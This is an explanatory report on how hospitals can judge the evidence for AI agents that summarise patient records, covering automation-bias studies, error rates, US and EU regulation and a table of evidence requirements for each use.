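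In both examples, people were assigned to look for mistakes. A doctor with ten minutes before an appointment has little time to do that, and experiments show that wrong advice can easily mislead clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI and about 11 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. Showing them how the model had reached its predictions did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

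Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by incorrect suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, both the least and the most experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced. Neither experiment involved summaries of patient records, so the size of the effect may differ when doctors read an agent's summaries, but there is little reason to expect it to disappear.

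Citations help a doctor find the source of a claim, but the myeloma study showed that checking them does not catch every error. Shah and colleagues also warn that people may check less as they get used to a tool. They recommend monitoring how often users open the source documents.

The value of having doctors review an agent's answers depends on what share of the errors they catch. If 7% of answers contain a serious error and doctors catch 80% of those errors, 1.4% of answers still mislead them. If they catch half, 3.5% do. A hospital can measure the share caught by planting errors in summaries of simulated patients and having doctors review them under normal time pressure. It should also measure how long the checking takes, because a doctor who verifies every line may lose the time that the agent was supposed to save.

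### The cost of waiting

Waiting for better evidence can also harm patients, because some have records that nobody has time to read. An agent's error rate does not include that harm. At Stanford, an automated task that sorts referrals helped reduce the backlog from five days to two. In another case, doctors had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without identifying the type of cancer. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, which led them to the answer.

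The size of the benefit is less certain than such cases suggest. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR's chat interface saves about $2.2 million worth of doctors' time a year, but they assume that each question saves ten minutes. They also point out that people often cannot use the saved minutes for other work.

The fairest comparison is with what would happen without the agent. One of Stanford's automated tasks screens 600 charts to find the 10 to 40 patients who may qualify for hospice care in the hospital. If staff would not otherwise read all those charts, and doctors keep referring patients as before, a patient the software misses is usually no worse off. A clinician checks the patients it flags. The hospital can therefore start using such a tool with moderate evidence and improve it over time. An agent that changes drug doses can harm a patient who would otherwise have received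 the right treatment, so delaying its use for more testing is much easier to justify.

### American rules

US law does not treat decision-support software as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Two are especially important for agents. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026), the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that person independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software.

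The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026. Its 2022 guidance called for software to offer more than one recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will now use "enforcement discretion" if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software, although the law has not changed. National Law Review notes that the new guidance also no longer lists urgent decisions among the features that make software fail the criterion on recommendations. A tool for urgent decisions could still fail the requirement for independent review if the doctor has no time to examine the reasons for its recommendation.

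The FDA's guidance does not mention artificial intelligence, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The day after issuing it, the agency withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). An agent that proposes a kidney referral and shows the relevant results may therefore fall outside device regulation. One that changes a prescription without review would not meet the four criteria, because no clinician would examine the basis for the change.

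Hospitals will also receive less information from suppliers. Since January 2025, developers of certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it includes, such as the tool's intended use, training data, known risks and test results. A rule called HTI-5, which the government finalised in October 2026, removes this requirement and the developers' duty to manage the tool's risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Congress's audit office.

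The health technology office behind the rule argued that clinicians rarely read this information during care and that producing it discouraged investment. Most of the public comments opposed the change, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some pointed out that hospital staff who choose and oversee software were the main readers. A hospital can still ask for the same 31 facts in its purchase contract, and an update with each new model, but it will need its own monitoring in any case.

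In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It recommends local testing, continuing quality checks, staff training and confidential reporting of safety problems. This is a useful list of what a hospital should organise, but it does not specify how accurate an agent must be.

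### European law and reporting guidelines

In the European Union, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device in class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. Hospitals can build devices for their own use without that assessment, but only under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

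A device that uses AI and needs an independent assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which requires risk management, logs and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. The medical device law already applies, but hospitals should check the AI Act's current start date and scope before they sign a contract.

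Researchers also have guidelines for what to report. TRIPOD-LLM, published in January 2025, has 19 main items for studies of language models in health care, including the model version, the instructions and how people judged the answers. It is meant to be kept up to date, so researchers should use the current version. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for the first small studies of decision-support AI with real patients, and its items include errors and how people used the system. These guidelines make a study easier to judge, but a study can follow every item and still show that an agent is unsafe. None of the American or European documents above sets a maximum rate of serious errors for an agent that summarises records.

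### What to require for each use

In the table below, "rule" marks a requirement of a law, contract or published policy. "Judgement" marks a recommendation that goes beyond those rules and is based on the sample-size calculations and on how agents and clinicians make mistakes.

| Use | Privacy evidence | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research hypothesis | The data agreement allows the agent and the place where its model runs (rule). The agent has no web access, or a test has measured how often it can identify patients (judgement). | Someone checks the query and about 30 charts, and researchers test the idea on other data before they publish it (judgement). |
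| Cohort count | The count meets the data holder's minimum (rule). Software enforces the minimum and checks each answer against earlier ones (judgement). | Someone who reads SQL checks the query, and clinicians review random charts from inside and outside the count (judgement). |
| Flag for a clinician to check | The law allows the agent to read identifiable charts for this purpose (rule). The agent can open only the charts that its user may open (judgement). | The clinician can review the reasons, if the tool is to stay outside US device regulation (rule). A local test and a silent run measure false and missed flags (judgement). |
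| Summary relied on in care | Any outside model provider has signed the necessary agreement (rule). Testers have tried and failed to obtain another patient's data (judgement). | About 300 patients with no serious error, a prospective trial and regular checks of random summaries (judgement). |
| Action without review | The same as for a summary (rule and judgement). The agent's permission covers one kind of action and expires (judgement). | Approval as a medical device where the law requires it (rule). About 3,000 cases of each risky action with no serious error, and a trial against usual care (judgement). |

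Checking the 30 charts for a research idea can reveal only a common fault, such as a query that selects the wrong patients. That is enough because other researchers will test the idea before anyone acts on it. If a hospital wants to base a treatment policy on the finding, it needs the evidence required for that use.

A 1% limit for summaries is close to the 1.3% rate of serious errors estimated for a single oncologist in the myeloma study. The agent in that study had a rate of 7%, so it would not have met the limit. A hospital could still use such an agent to show doctors where to look in the chart, if the doctors confirm anything that affects treatment. If each review took 20 minutes, as in *PhysicianBench*, checking 300 summaries would take 100 hours. That is reasonable for a tool that thousands of doctors will use, but excessive for one researcher's question.

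Duke's security review is an example of the privacy test for a summary. Over four months, testers tried to extract one patient's data while working in another's record, and failed. They also found weaknesses, including a version of Scout that had no check of its own on which patients a user could see and relied on the hospital's record system instead. Duke corrected these problems before the wider launch.

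The evidence is least complete for letting agents act without review. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best model completed about 70% of 300 tasks in a simulated record system, including ordering tests and drugs. Newer models are much better, but GPT-5.5 still completed only 28% of the harder *PhysicianBench* tasks in all three attempts. Checking 3,000 cases of a single kind of action, at 20 minutes each, would take 1,000 hours. A hospital could begin with actions that are quick to check and easy to undo, such as booking a repeat creatinine test, and continue to require a doctor's signature for every change to a drug.
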